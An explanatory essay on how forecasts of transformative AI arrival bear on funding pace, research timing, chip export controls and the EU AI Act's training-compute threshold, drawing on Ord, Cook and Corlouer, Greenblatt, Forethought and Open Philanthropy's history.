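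Long projects are more likely to finish in time if growth slows. In this model, an eight-year programme that starts at the end of 2026 has a 53% chance if growth slows and a 37% chance if it continues. In the slow case, extending a project from four years to eight lowers its chance by only 8 percentage points, because most of the risk of running out of time has passed by 2030.

80,000 Hours gives its own very rough odds: 40% for AI with transformative effects in the next few years, 30% for a later arrival before 2036, and 30% for everything else. It warns that each could move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. If we take the 40% to cover 2027–2029 and the first 30% to cover 2030–2035, the chance of such AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls from about 16% in the first period to 11% in the second. This fall is much smaller than in the simple model, and smaller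 than the article's description of a "moment of truth" around 2028–2032 might suggest.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller fall. If AI is earning trillions of dollars, companies can pay to relax many of the limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and its customers could finance far more. AI systems may also do enough of the research to make up for the extra people that companies can no longer find.

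Another objection is that the bottleneck may not be compute. Dwarkesh Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), reported that his timelines lengthened after he spent more than a hundred hours trying to build tools from language models for his production work. He thinks the models lack fundamental abilities, including continual learning, which lets a human employee improve on the job. If researchers need a new idea, their yearly chance of finding it may not fall much when chip production slows, although they need chips to test ideas. When a 3% yearly chance of such a breakthrough is added to the simple model, the overall yearly chance falls by half, from 14% to about 7%, instead of by two-thirds.

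The timing of the slowdown is also uncertain. A recession or a war over Taiwan could cut investment before 2028. That would lower the chance of arrival before 2030, and a funder who had spent everything on that period would have little left for the longer wait.

### Broad timelines and slow-growing projects

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates, arguing that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow one. Many of them also have wide ranges themselves. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives a 10% chance that AI won't match top human experts until after 2050.

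Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister might pick the most convenient date because no expert can rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Or the minister might wait for better evidence, which will probably come only when AI is about to transform the world and only the crudest responses are still possible.

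Ord also points out that a later arrival would happen in a different world. By 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections. Today's leading AI companies may have collapsed after overspending, China may have invaded Taiwan, and widespread unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Work that depends on knowing today's executives or politicians would be less useful then. Ord therefore suggests that people preparing for a later arrival should be slower to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now, and should avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for a decade.

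Long timelines favour projects that grow. Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, in 2009. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He lists new research fields, organisations, books and training programmes as projects of this kind. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be their best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

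Whether growth is worth waiting for depends on the yearly chance that AI arrives first. Waiting a year pays if

(1 + growth rate) × (1 − chance that AI arrives that year) > 1

Waiting is justified if resources grow by more than 13% a year under the simple model's 12% chance, or by about 4% a year under the 4% chance after a slowdown. Researchers at Forethought estimate that the effective altruism community, from which much of this work comes, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Only the upper part of that range would justify waiting before 2030, but any rate in the range would afterwards.

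Ord had worked through the question of timing much earlier. In July 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, started from what he called *nearsightedness*. People can't see distant threats clearly, so someone who spends ten years on AI safety may choose the wrong part of the problem or do work that others would have done anyway. He thought that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later. Four other effects favour early work:

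- *Course setting*: changing direction helps more if it happens before people have gone far the wrong way.
- *Self-improvement*: training or better management pays off for longer if it comes early.
- *Growth*: an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth*: some research has to happen in stages, and extra people can't do all the stages at once.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on growth, training and strategy, and leave most of the specific research until later. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, then more than 25 years away.

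That decade has ended. Ord's median is now 2038, so by his reasoning a larger share of effort should go into specific research now than in 2014. Another safety researcher has independently guessed that most of the field's work is at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. If so, a funder should keep enough people and money available for the years just before transformative AI.

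People disagree about whether the current mix is right. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do much more to prepare for AI arriving early. He suspects that AI safety specialists already give that possibility too much weight, though he admits that nobody can see everything they are doing. One reader of his essay disagreed, arguing that research on problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) almost never considers how to solve them if AI comes soon.

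### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a mathematical model to address the same question for money. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year it chooses how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influencing AI developers, and how much to save. Savings earn a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates.

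The best plans spent much more than funders were spending in 2022, which was at most 3% of their capital a year. The table shows the approximate average rate for the rest of that decade:

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–6.5% |

The shape of the curve explains why difficulty has opposite effects at the two ends of the table. If the problem is hard and AI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. If the problem is hard and AI is far away, the funder does better to save until it can afford to reach that part.

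Cook and Corlouer compared these plans with spending a constant 4% a year. When AI safety was moderately difficult, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms if the median forecast was 2030, and by 15% if it was 2040. When AI safety was hard and the median was 2050, the gain was less than 2%.

A reserve is also useful if there is a clear warning. In a version of the model where the funder learns that AI is six months away and can spend 10% of its money in that time, the chance of success rises by 36% compared with no warning. But the warning also raises the best rate of spending beforehand, so it doesn't justify hoarding.

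These results depend on guesses about returns, difficulty and growth. The main version assumed that the community's capital was growing 20% a year and that growth would slow to 8.5% over ten years. The FTX Foundation, one of the two large funders named in the article, lost its money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate, but the rate stayed above actual spending even with assumed growth of 5%.

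A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it odd that spending peaked after the most likely date for AGI to arrive, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. A late peak can make sense if capital grows faster than the chance of spending it in time falls, but a real funder might doubt that its investments will grow that fast. Another reader thought the 2% yearly discount for other disasters was much too high.

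A rival model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, puts the best spending rate at no more than 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. Its author says the model is incorrect, though perhaps not in ways that matter. In both models, earlier AI arrival favours faster spending, but the rates differ by up to a factor of seven, so a funder shouldn't take a precise rate from either.

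### Who should act on short timelines?

Greenblatt argues for concentrating on short timelines, though he agrees with much of Ord's essay. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, which is high enough to justify a great deal of preparation. He also expects each person's work to do more good if timelines are short, because few people are working on the problem now and governments will probably pay more attention if AI takes longer. Those who act soon can target the companies, methods and politicians that already matter. The danger may also be greater if AI arrives quickly, which leaves more risk to reduce. He thinks work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI arrives later, while work designed for 2040 is less likely to help in 2028.

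Forethought's researchers accept that an early arrival would probably be more dangerous, but they add a consideration that this argument leaves out. Preventing AI from seizing control is worth more if the future that follows would be good:

value of preventing a takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two of the researchers estimated the last term for different arrival dates by multiplying four probabilities. These are the chances that no tiny group seizes power, that no war or pandemic ruins the future, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that they then reflect and bargain well. A score of 1 means a future close to the best possible:

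| Full automation of AI research by the end of | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The researchers differ by a factor of three to five on how good the future would be, but both rate it highest for an arrival in 2035. An early arrival raises the risk that a small group uses AI to take power, and a late one makes it more likely that an authoritarian China leads. On these figures, if 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, someone should focus on 2027 instead of 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more with a 2027 arrival.

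They think experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Donors are less likely to, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. With more time, donors can build up organisations gradually and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research. For work on improving the future if a takeover is avoided, the researchers favour scenarios more than ten years away, because humanity is more likely to survive the transition in those.

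The researchers call these estimates rough and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the highest value on short timelines. Their distinction between people and money seems more reliable than the numbers. A specialist can switch projects in a month, while a foundation needs grantees who can use its money. The case for acting on short timelines is therefore strongest for people who already have the skills. A large foundation can support them now while also funding projects that need ten years.

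### What Open Philanthropy believed and funded

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) paid for the best-known compute-based forecast and had billions of dollars to spend. If any organization has used such forecasts to make large decisions, it should be this one.

However, Open Philanthropy made its main decision, to prioritize the risks of advanced AI, in 2016, four years before Ajeya Cotra's draft report appeared. Holden Karnofsky wrote that year that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Cotra's model can't have been the reason Open Philanthropy entered the field or made these grants. Her report also didn't make an early arrival look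 less likely than Karnofsky had said, since her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036.

Eliezer Yudkowsky blames Open Philanthropy more than Cotra for the report's influence. He believes the organisation was guided by her estimate and promoted it, when it should have seen that the method was bad. He says his 2021 critique had almost no effect on its views, as he had expected. In his view, a median of 2050 made a respected funder, and people who trusted it, less urgent than they should have been.

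A defender replied that the report had never claimed much confidence. Many people in effective altruism had even longer timelines than the report's in 2020, so it moved them in the right direction. Its footnotes mentioned that some of Cotra's advisers expected AI sooner, and she shortened her own timelines considerably two years later. The defender also suspected that Yudkowsky overestimated how attached Open Philanthropy was to any particular forecast.

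Daniel Kokotajlo's experience is another reason not to blame the method. He put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. At the time he called her report the best thing written about AI timelines. Yudkowsky repeated his suspicion that people choose the inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo agreed that forecasters often do this, but said that experimenting with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, a funder using Cotra's method didn't have to plan around 2050.

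We can infer little about what Open Philanthropy believed from its slow spending. Funders in the field were spending at most 3% of their capital a year in 2022, which is below the optimal rate in Cook and Corlouer's model even for a median timeline of 2050. Under the rival model, spending a few per cent a year is reasonable on any timeline. A shortage of good projects would also have slowed spending.

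Compute-based timelines probably affected how Open Philanthropy described and debated the problem more than whether it funded work on AI. They may also have affected the balance between quick and slow projects, since a median forecast of 2050 makes slow ones, such as scholarships and new academic fields, look safer. Outsiders would need to see the reasoning behind individual grants to test this. By 2024 its staff were at least thinking about leverage, since Multiplier used a survey conducted at Open Philanthropy.

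### Chips, export controls and training thresholds

A forecaster who thinks compute drives AI progress is likely to look for ways to control compute. Governments can restrict or count chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Funders who share this view tend to support research on chip supply, export controls and rules based on training compute, while those who put more trust in output measures tend to support better tests and rules based on what models can do.

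The value of export controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies will have had little time to replace the chips they couldn't buy if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but 13 years if it arrives in 2035. Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by 2035, because they gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. He reports that White House officials considered this possibility but were focused on shorter timelines.

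The gradual and split forecasts show how much this could matter. Suppose controls do 10 units of good if AI arrives within eight years, 5 units of harm if it arrives in the following twelve, and make no difference after that. Their expected value is −1 on the gradual forecast and +4 on the split one, though both forecasts have the same median.

Some regulators use training compute as a warning sign. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. GPT-4 would exceed the threshold at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23, would not.

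The threshold has practical advantages. A company can calculate before training starts whether the rules will apply. Benchmarks can't give regulators that much notice, because they require a model to test. Small developers rarely have to worry about the rules, because performing 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

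But the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer at the end of 2026 needs only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, close to what GPT-3 used, to match what took 10^25 at the end of 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act. Lowering the threshold that far would catch many large but unremarkable models, but if regulators leave it where it is, they will miss small models as capable as the ones that first worried them.

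The Act also leaves a gap for longer reasoning, because it counts the compute developers use to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating training data, but not the compute customers later use to get answers. By Ord's rough conversion, 1,000 times as much inference compute is equivalent to 100 times as much training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could then perform like one trained with 9 × 10^26, which is more than Grok 4 used. In a similar example from 80,000 Hours, a customer pays $100,000 instead of $1 for an answer that would otherwise be unavailable for two years. Hardly anyone would pay that for everyday work, but an attacker with a valuable target might.

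Regulators can't close this gap by adding the compute spent on one dangerous task to the training total. OpenAI said its models produced more than 100 billion tokens while working on a famous mathematical problem that it claims to have solved. If they used a trillion parameters for each token (OpenAI hasn't published the number), this took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU threshold.

Export controls have the same weakness when they limit arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with an earlier version of the American rules. The chip performs about a seventh as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

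The European Commission can classify a model below the 10^25 FLOP training threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold. Regulators could use training compute to decide which models to examine first, then test each one with several reasoning budgets, including some far larger than an ordinary customer would pay for.
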